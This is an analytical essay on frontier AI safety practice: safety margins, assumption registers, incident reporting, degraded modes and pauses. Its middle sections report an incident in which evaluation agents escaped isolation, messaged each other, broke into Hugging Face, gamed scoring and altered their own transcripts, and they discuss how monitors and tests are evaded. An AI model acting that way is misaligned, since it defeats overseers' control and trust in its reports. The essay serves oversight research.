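Anthropic avoided one such argument. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of the threshold. Writing a report is far less of a burden than delaying a model, so the company had less reason to dispute whether one was due.

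In principle, the two costs determine how wide a margin should be. Let *c* be the cost of one month of unnecessary restrictions and *D* the cost of one month without a needed safeguard. Moving the trigger a month earlier wastes *c* if the safeguard would have been in time anyway and saves *D* if it would have been late. The developer should keep moving it earlier until

P(late) = c / (c + D).

If a month without the safeguard is 19 times as bad as a month of needless restrictions, the margin should leave a 5% chance that the safeguard arrives late. If the two are equally bad, it should leave a 50% chance, which is what a developer gets by planning around its median forecast. Nobody can reliably estimate this ratio for biological weapons, but a developer that uses a median forecast for a catastrophic danger is implicitly treating a late safeguard as no worse than an early one.

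### Shorter intervals and earlier preparation

Under the formula, developers can narrow the margin without accepting more risk by testing more often or by doing more of the work on safeguards before capabilities reach the trigger. The table shows the factor by which the guarded level must exceed the trigger.

| Months between tests | Months to put the safeguard in place | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
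|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With monthly tests and a safeguard that takes a month to activate, the margin hardly depends on the growth rate. Estimates of that rate differ widely, but a developer that cannot forecast progress can still keep the margin small by responding quickly.

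Cutting a month from the interval between tests reduces the required safety margin exactly as much as cutting a month from the time needed to add safeguards, but more frequent tests can be less effective. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, the allowance for growth rose by a factor of 1.7, assuming capabilities double every four months. The change was worthwhile if the less frequent tests brought out at least 1.7 times as much ability, but Anthropic published no figures that would show whether they did. A developer can also combine thorough tests with lighter, more frequent ones. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and may run lighter versions of its warning tests to check whether later versions need another full assessment.

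Preparing safeguards early avoids this trade-off. In October 2024, Anthropic was already building the filters, monitoring and access controls that its policy would require for more dangerous models. It activated them in May 2025, at least seven months later (Anthropic, 2026). If the company had started building only when a test showed that it needed them, it would have needed a safety margin of a factor of 3.4 to cover those seven months, at one doubling every four months. The time between tests would have required a further margin.

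A developer that prepares protections early may prepare for the wrong danger. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which protections future models will need, and may choose them only when a model reaches a critical level. Waiting could save the company from building something useless, but it would then need time to design the protections as well as build them. Shah and colleagues suggest preparing protections according to forecasts of when models will reach a threshold, and favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing systems.

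A developer can also separate the decision to build a safeguard from the decision to use it. If capabilities double every four months, tests are six months apart, and construction takes six months, work has to start at one-eighth of the guarded level, but nobody needs to face restrictions yet. If the developer then switches to monthly tests and can turn on the finished safeguard immediately, it can wait to do so until a model reaches 84% of the guarded level. The early trigger then costs money but restricts hardly any harmless models, so the developer also has less incentive to explain it away.

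Safeguards need different triggers because they take different amounts of time to put in place. Raman and colleagues suggest setting earlier thresholds for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, since new physical defences take longer than software patches. For the slowest safeguards, a capability trigger is impractical. If a secure data centre takes two years to build, tests are six months apart, and capability doubles every four months, the trigger would have to be set at 1/181 of the guarded level. For a 40-hour horizon, that is about 13 minutes, which the best models passed long ago. A developer that expects to need such a data centre therefore has to start building it based on a forecast.

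## Detecting that a design assumption has failed

A safety margin is useful only if someone notices when it is shrinking. The Thames planners watch ten indicators to detect this. An AI developer relies on a wider range of assumptions about what its models can do, how they behave and whether its test environments are closed. It therefore needs to know who is checking each assumption.

An *assumption register* lists each assumption with an observable sign that it has failed, someone who watches for that sign, and the required response. The entries below are examples for a developer that tests and sells a model with strong cyber skills.

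| Assumption | Early sign of failure | Late sign of failure | Who watches | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test cannot reach the internet | An agent tries to get around a restriction | An agent enters an outside system | Security team | Stop the test until someone has explained the sign |
| Agents in separate tests cannot communicate | An agent leaves a note that others could read | Agents share answers | Research team | Stop the tests and discard their results |
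| The model is below the level that needs stronger safeguards | Test scores approach the trigger | A user does something that the tests had ruled out | Evaluation team | Add the stronger safeguards |
| Filters stop harmful requests | Testers get past the filters more often | A criminal uses the model in an attack | Misuse team | Limit access until the filters work |

Early signs, such as trends in test scores and near misses, appear while the developer can still prevent harm. Late signs are harder to dispute, but someone may have been harmed before they appear. The developer should decide in advance how to respond to an early sign, because it usually has a possible innocent explanation, and people who want to finish a test will be inclined to believe that explanation.

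### Incidents as weakened claims

A safety case already supplies much of the first column, because its claims depend on the developer's assumptions. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting rule based on such claims. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a case that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that case, within 24 hours of discovering the event.

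This definition includes near misses, as older industries' rules do. In 2024, the operator of a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment, which helps keep radioactive material in if the core melts, had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core was about to melt. American laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

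In Ortega's worked example, a developer claims that its model could help with a cyberattack but that its safeguards reliably prevent this. Staff then discover that someone has used the model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. If the attack has not started, a rule based on actual harm would not yet require a report. Under Ortega's rule, the staff look up the claim about safeguards, see that the event weakens it and phone a government agency six hours after the discovery. They explain what happened, what they have blocked and what they know about the attacker. The agency warns the grid's operators.

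Twenty days after the report, the agency starts investigating the cause and finds a new way around the model's filter. It then requires every developer whose safety case overlooked this kind of email attack to add it, not only the company whose assumption failed.

The OECD's broader definition covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega objects that staff on call may not know enough about a field such as water systems to judge what is plausible. Comparing an event with a written claim is easier, but it gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would solve that problem, but deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim takes some of the judgement that the narrower definition was meant to avoid.

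Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its test environment is closed, then sees something that is 20 times as likely if the environment is open as if it is closed. Its confidence should fall to 83%. A second, independent sign of the same strength should reduce it to 20%. If two teams each know of only one sign, both might reasonably carry on even though anyone who knew of both would stop, which is a good reason to keep the register in one place.

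### What the law requires developers to report

Under the European code of practice and California's SB 53, the deadlines for reporting an incident run from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
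| European code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| European code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the case | 24 hours |

These duties mostly concern late signs. SB 53 makes one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

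The European code comes closer to requiring a register. When developers report on a model, they must list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting its risks would no longer hold. This list covers the assumptions and, in part, the signs of failure, but the code does not require developers to name someone to watch for each sign. Ziosi argues that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports.

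### The Hugging Face incident

The assumption that failed in the Hugging Face break-in was that test environments would stay isolated. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The dates below come from the company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of this activity at about this time |
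| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff trace the activity to a cyber evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and repairs it, then resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the break-in on 16 July |
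| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates and stops the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and informs the public on 21 July |

OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first obtained it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

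OpenAI was also partly lucky to get the alert that led it to the answer. The alert concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, and those actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without them, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators, who had already found traces of OpenAI's systems.

The three earlier signs reached different people. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know that agents had been communicating with each other, or did not see why it mattered. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found but did not question the assumption that the agents were isolated, and the agents found another way out within a day of the evaluations resuming.

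Under Ortega's definition, the observation in late May would already have been an incident, because it weakened the claim that the environment was closed. With a 24-hour deadline, a government agency would have learned of it about six weeks before the break-in. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered this incident. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, and this incident is a strong argument for requiring them.

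### What the investigations found

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to a rare combination of unsolvable tasks, models that kept trying, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. OpenAI reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It also accepts that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response.

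METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

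METR's investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR did not examine the events in training or check OpenAI's account, so OpenAI is the only source for the warning missed in May.

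The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

### From the first sign to a decision

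Besides pausing some training, OpenAI added separate layers of protection to isolate its test environments better. It also now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

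OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes during its most advanced training, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It aims to notify staff within another 30 minutes, and they then have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. If the first check catches suspicious activity and every step takes its full time, staff decide 90 minutes after it begins. That is fast enough for an attack that takes a day to develop, but too slow for one that takes an hour.

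OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the isolation failed and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. These are OpenAI's own figures, and according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), nobody has published an independent check of them.

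Replaying a known incident is a weak test of a monitor. In its investigation, OpenAI had deliberately improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the monitor catches the same incident on replay, that shows the company learned from it, but it says much less about whether the monitor would catch a different one.

The replay also leaves out false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million tasks, ten of which involve an escape. A monitor that catches 95% of escapes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks raises about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. Staff who receive them all will soon stop taking them seriously. If a second reviewer confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, staff see about nine real alarms and ten false ones. OpenAI uses several layers of review for this reason, starting with checks that take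 little compute and investigating suspicious cases in more depth.

A case from September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it beforehand. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI reports that its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, while the training was still running. Detection was far faster than in July, but the assumption of isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began to strengthen the isolation.

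Detection took much longer in the Medicare portal case. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The developer learned of this in August, at least one month and possibly three months later, and reported it to the government in September. The reporting deadlines in the European code and SB 53 start only when the developer finds out, so neither limits how long finding out can take. A developer that monitors poorly can therefore meet every reporting deadline and still leave the government uninformed for months.

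The Medicare case also shows a problem with detection statistics. In July, no average of detection times would have included it, because nobody had detected it yet. An average of 15 minutes may mean that a company finds problems quickly, or that it misses the ones that take longer to find.

### Test recognition and hidden reasoning

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If testers see no misconduct in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so 300 clean tests give a limit of 1%. But suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 tests provide information about its normal behaviour, and the limit rises to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, running more tests does not help. Testers rarely know what share a model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for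 it.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew that they were in an evaluation and behaved worse because of it. Some kept attacking for days after they had the correct answer because of what they believed about the scoring. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it shows that a result from one setting can be badly wrong in another.

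The other limit concerns a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Monitors can easily catch a plan if the model writes it down, as many agents did in July. A more capable model may need fewer written steps for the same task, leaving monitors less to read. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

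An agent's transcript may also be false. METR found that the agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained altered passages. All the alterations METR saw were small, but a reviewer that reads only the transcript can still miss both the misconduct and the attempt to hide it.

A register should therefore include signs of failure that do not depend on what the model writes. The first layer of OpenAI's system looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, though Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether this works for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. For sensitive work, a later layer compares the transcript with network records. A log of outside connections can reveal that isolation has failed even if the model wrote nothing about it, provided the agents cannot change the log.

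## Degraded modes: what happens once an assumption has failed

When a network log shows that an agent has left its test environment, someone has to decide what may keep running. In June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff made that decision only after an alert, and they let the evaluation continue. A degraded-mode plan settles most of that decision in advance by stating when to enter the reduced state, which functions stop and which continue, who may order the change, how much time they have, and what evidence allows a return to normal.

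A standard can easily leave out what evidence is needed to return to normal operation. If it does, the restriction ends when the pressure to lift it becomes strong enough, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

### How an automated car gives up control

Automated driving has the most developed rules of this kind. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, defines a driving system's *operational design domain* as the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain types of road, weather and times of day. It defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The operational design domain is a kind of design basis, but the car itself has to detect, while moving, when it is about to leave that domain.

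UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. The manufacturer must declare the situations in which the system has to hand back control, and the system must detect them and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre": it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately.

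For an event that the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never reacts. At speed *v*, with a waiting time *τ* and braking *a*, the distance needed is

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

If the system waits ten seconds and then brakes at the normal limit, the vehicle travels about 200 metres before stopping from 60 km/h and about 520 metres from 130 km/h. A system that could recognise the end of its domain only 300 metres ahead would therefore be acceptable at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

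The regulation also restricts the return to automated driving after the manoeuvre. The driver can continue manually but must restart the engine before switching the system back on. A restart is weak evidence that the fault has gone, but requiring one prevents the car from resuming automated driving by itself.

### When the safe stop does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its planned response to a side impact was to pull over, which was meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later,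 and the company recalled the software in 950 cars.

The car's fallback worked as designed, but it was designed for a different kind of accident. The car would have done less harm by staying where it was, though staying put would be wrong on a railway crossing. No single stopping place is safe in every case, so the fallback depends on the car correctly identifying its situation when it may have just misjudged its surroundings.

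A fallback can also fail because too many vehicles need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, another robotaxi company, could treat the affected junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo wrote afterwards that a spike in requests had created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. When many cars in a fleet wait for the same reason, they can block streets that fire engines need.

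### Constraints on agents inside a company

Carmakers can list the road and weather conditions in which they have tested their cars. A developer that lets AI agents write code and run experiments needs a similar boundary around the agents' tasks. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) derive such boundaries with methods from aviation and other hazardous industries. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the agents change in time to prevent serious harm. The company they studied is a generic one reconstructed from public documents, so the constraints they derive are candidates for a real developer to check.

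If an agent is working on a problem outside its validated range, the company must detect this and either halt the task or continue it in a degraded mode with more oversight. That mode lasts until the company reassigns the task or validates the agent for it. If losses have already occurred, staff must quarantine the agent's outputs and verify or redo the work. If a model proves more capable than its safeguards assumed, the company must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

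When agents act faster than their overseers can detect problems and intervene, the company must slow the agents or hold back their outputs. If agents produce 600 changes an hour and reviewers can check 400, holding outputs creates a backlog that grows by 200 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 1,600 changes are waiting, and the newest will wait four hours for review. Holding outputs can handle a short burst, but if agents keep outpacing reviewers, the company has to slow the agents or add reviewers.

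The company must also preserve its ability to shut the agents down and roll back their work. If it finds a dependency that prevents this, it must restore the ability before the agents continue any safety-relevant work. If the normal shutdown fails and causes losses, the company must isolate the agent by other means, such as cutting off its network access or revoking its credentials.

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage, as with the robotaxi. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent halted after deleting the old version of something but before writing the new one. An agent may also have started other processes that keep running after it stops. Needless stops make staff less willing to order or obey the next one. A developer can reduce the risk from half-finished changes by making agents work on copies until a change is complete, which also makes rollback easier.

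Someone must have the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model. The study found that published documents describe these powers without naming who holds them, although they do name an executive-level safety team that can authorise internal use before a full audit is complete. A company may well have assigned the powers privately, but outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI's documents now partly fill this gap. OpenAI explains that under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That can work for a product release but is far too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity themselves when an alert is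 among the most severe. This leaves open who decides if the teams disagree. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that US lawmakers were also stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### OpenAI's responses in 2026

OpenAI's measures ranged from restricting one set of abilities to giving up a release. The table lists them roughly in order of how much each one stopped.

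| Response | What prompted it | Published condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions (September) | Finding that Astra had reached Critical | None stated |
| Pause in internal use of a long-running model (before 20 July) | Unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed | None beforehand; OpenAI later described its tests of the new safeguards |
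| Pause in some internal work with Astra (7 August) | Critical not ruled out | The activity meets stricter security controls |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber results | Stronger environments and wider monitoring, with no published pass mark |
| Pause in training and internal use of the most capable models (September) | A model in training reached the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards |
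| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (28 September) | Poor results on alignment tests | None stated |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest account of restoring access after a pause, in this case the one before July. The company says it built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

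Replaying known failures is a better basis for return to service than a promise to be careful, although it doesn't test for failures that nobody has seen yet. The new monitor can also pause a session and alert the user. The user, who often wants the work finished, then decides whether the alarm was false and the model can continue.

The August measures came closest to a planned degraded mode. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided which workloads could safely resume, one by one. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, which makes sense because a company needs that research to end the restriction. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the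 model activity being monitored.

An engineer can check whether work on Astra meets the stricter controls that OpenAI listed on 7 August, such as isolated test environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. That condition is much harder to check without a written Critical standard.

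*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September, after the second loss of isolation, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could test that condition. OpenAI's actions before restarting were more convincing. Teams of its agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws, some of which gave them a route to the internet. The company fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

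Trying to break the defences gives much better evidence of whether they work than waiting for trouble does. If isolation failed at random about once every 60 days, the chance of seeing no failure in 11 days would be e^(−11/60), or 83%, even if nobody had fixed anything. It would take about 180 quiet days to bring that chance down to 5%. The September pause suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, since it began about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

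OpenAI described these tests publicly on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not question the evidence before the restart. Models in training no longer had internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same report covers a separate pilot review, in which METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

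OpenAI had published no entry condition for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) and was less honest with users about its actions. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release and shifted to making future models safer. It did not publish the bar or the model's scores.

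Shelving a model before release is the easiest fallback for customers, because none of them depends on it yet. Shelving does not remove the danger inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs' requests to its models and can prevent further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). It is *fail-closed*, so all requests are blocked if the service itself fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this mode already covered research on the most advanced models and would extend to the rest within days.

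### When a developer has nothing to fall back on

All these measures rely on OpenAI's control of the computers that run its models. A developer gives up that kind of control when it publishes a model's weights. Any degraded mode then has to be carried out by defenders, who might, for example, disconnect vulnerable equipment until someone can repair it. A developer therefore has to decide what the fallback will be before it publishes the weights.

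One company's pause also doesn't stop its competitors. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. On 14 August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging, which could put them on different release schedules while both prepared to sell shares.

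How much a pause by one company achieves depends on the danger. If the company's own agents might escape, stopping them removes that danger for as long as they are stopped, whatever competitors do. If the danger is that a new ability will reach the world too soon, a pause can delay it by no more than the company's lead, assuming that its nearest rival carries on at the same speed. A company that is one month ahead and pauses for three months delays the ability by only one month. OpenAI's summer pause mainly addressed the first kind of danger, so Anthropic's decision did not make it pointless.

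A developer may also be unable to stop because customers depend on its models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued during the August pause. Pausing training mostly delays the developer and costs it money, but withdrawing a model that people already use can cause harm outside the company, in places the developer may not know about.

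### Hospitals and banks that must carry on

A hospital might have ten radiologists who can each read 100 scans a day with a model's help and 70 without it. If 900 scans arrive every day, the department normally keeps up. Without the model, it falls behind by 200 scans a day, so an 11-day outage leaves 2,200 unread. When the model returns, the department can read only 100 more scans a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 22 days. The hospital's plan therefore has to cover which scans to read first, as well as how to work without the model.

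Existing rules require much of this without mentioning AI. American hospitals that take part in Medicare must have an emergency plan based on an "all-hazards" assessment, which the government says includes equipment failures, cyberattacks and interruptions in normal supplies. They must also test their plans twice a year. As with the American rule for nuclear plants that lose power, a hospital does not need to predict why a supplier might withdraw its AI model.

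The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms in the EU, including banks, to have an exit strategy for any outside computer service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan the transition and test the plan. Hospitals could do the same, but a second supplier is not enough by itself. The first supplier may stop within minutes, and a hospital needs time to check that another model works on its patients, so staff have to be able to work without either model in the meantime. The second supplier may also lack capacity if thousands of customers switch at once.

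Working without a model also requires skills that may fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Still, a hospital that relies on doctors as its fallback should have them practise without the model and measure the results.

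### Agreeing on responses beforehand

A hospital can plan better if it knows when a supplier would withdraw a model, and developers can pause more safely if they know what their competitors would do. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies have concentrated on preventing failures and done little to coordinate their responses to them. In a crisis, they would discuss some of the most important decisions for the first time, or act without knowing how the others reason.

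Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans for each. A plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. Suppose a developer's plan is to withdraw a model within an hour of a severe alert, while a hospital's plan assumes a week's notice. The authority could find the conflict in time to change one of the plans.

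The registry could work even if people disagreed about how likely each scenario is. In experiments on climate agreements, people who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay contributed less to avoiding crossing it, even if they wanted to cooperate, partly because they expected others to hold back. Filed plans could ease this problem by giving each organisation some reason to expect the others to act.

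The main objection is that a company may abandon its plan when following it becomes expensive. Mengesha accepts much of this. The company that slows down bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, and vague plans leave it free to bargain with regulators and competitors. He also notes that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. This is a kind of agreed response, but it encourages developers to match the weakest safeguards among them.

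His remedy includes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its declared trigger. If breaking the promise is worth *g* to the company, and the authority would detect and penalise the breach with probability *q*, a bond of size *B* removes the financial incentive only when

qB > g.

If a month's lead is worth $200 million and the authority catches half of all breaches, the bond has to exceed $400 million to deter a breach. Few companies would volunteer to post that much, and the sum grows with the value of being first. A registry without large penalties can still be useful for promises that are easier to keep, such as warning other developers and hospitals within a day. For a promise to stop training while a rival catches up, the registry would probably need the force of law.

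## Expiry dates and revision rules

An authority that approves a developer's safety plan in January relies on evidence about January's models. If time horizons double every four months, the developer's December models may have horizons nearly seven times as long, with the same plan still in force. If the approval has no end date, a regulator or critic has to show that it no longer holds, usually with evidence that only the developer has. With an expiry date, the developer has to make the case again.

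The main reason to make approvals expire by default is that a growing hazard can make an approval wrong even if nobody has made a mistake or changed the plan. When the hazard is stable, renewal is mostly paperwork, because last year's evidence is still good.

An approval's terms could let hospitals continue their existing uses of a model for some months after the approval lapses, while barring the developer from adding customers or connecting new tools.

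### Review by calendar, event or growth

A standard can require a review on a set date, after a particular event, or after a measured amount of growth. Anthropic's policies have used all three.

| Trigger | Example from Anthropic's policies | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A risk report every three to six months | Nobody has to notice anything | Too slow if progress speeds up |
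| Event | An analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Responds to the change itself | Someone has to recognise the event |
| Growth | New tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute (no longer in force) | Comes sooner when progress is faster | Misses gains that the measure leaves out |

A fixed expiry date works well as a backstop for the other two triggers. Suppose a developer makes ten important changes a year and its staff recognise eight of them as reasons for a review. Without an expiry date, six unreviewed changes accumulate in three years. If approval expires every six months, reviewers can examine each missed change at the next renewal, after three months on average. Where a usable measure of growth exists, the growth trigger shortens the interval when six months is too long.

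### How long DeepMind's safety case lasts

Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It says a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how people are overseeing it. DeepMind concludes from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They recommend asking every developer how long its safety case remains valid and why. DeepMind's answer relies on its alert thresholds, but the company is building some of the abilities that the case assumes are absent. The reviewers therefore want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

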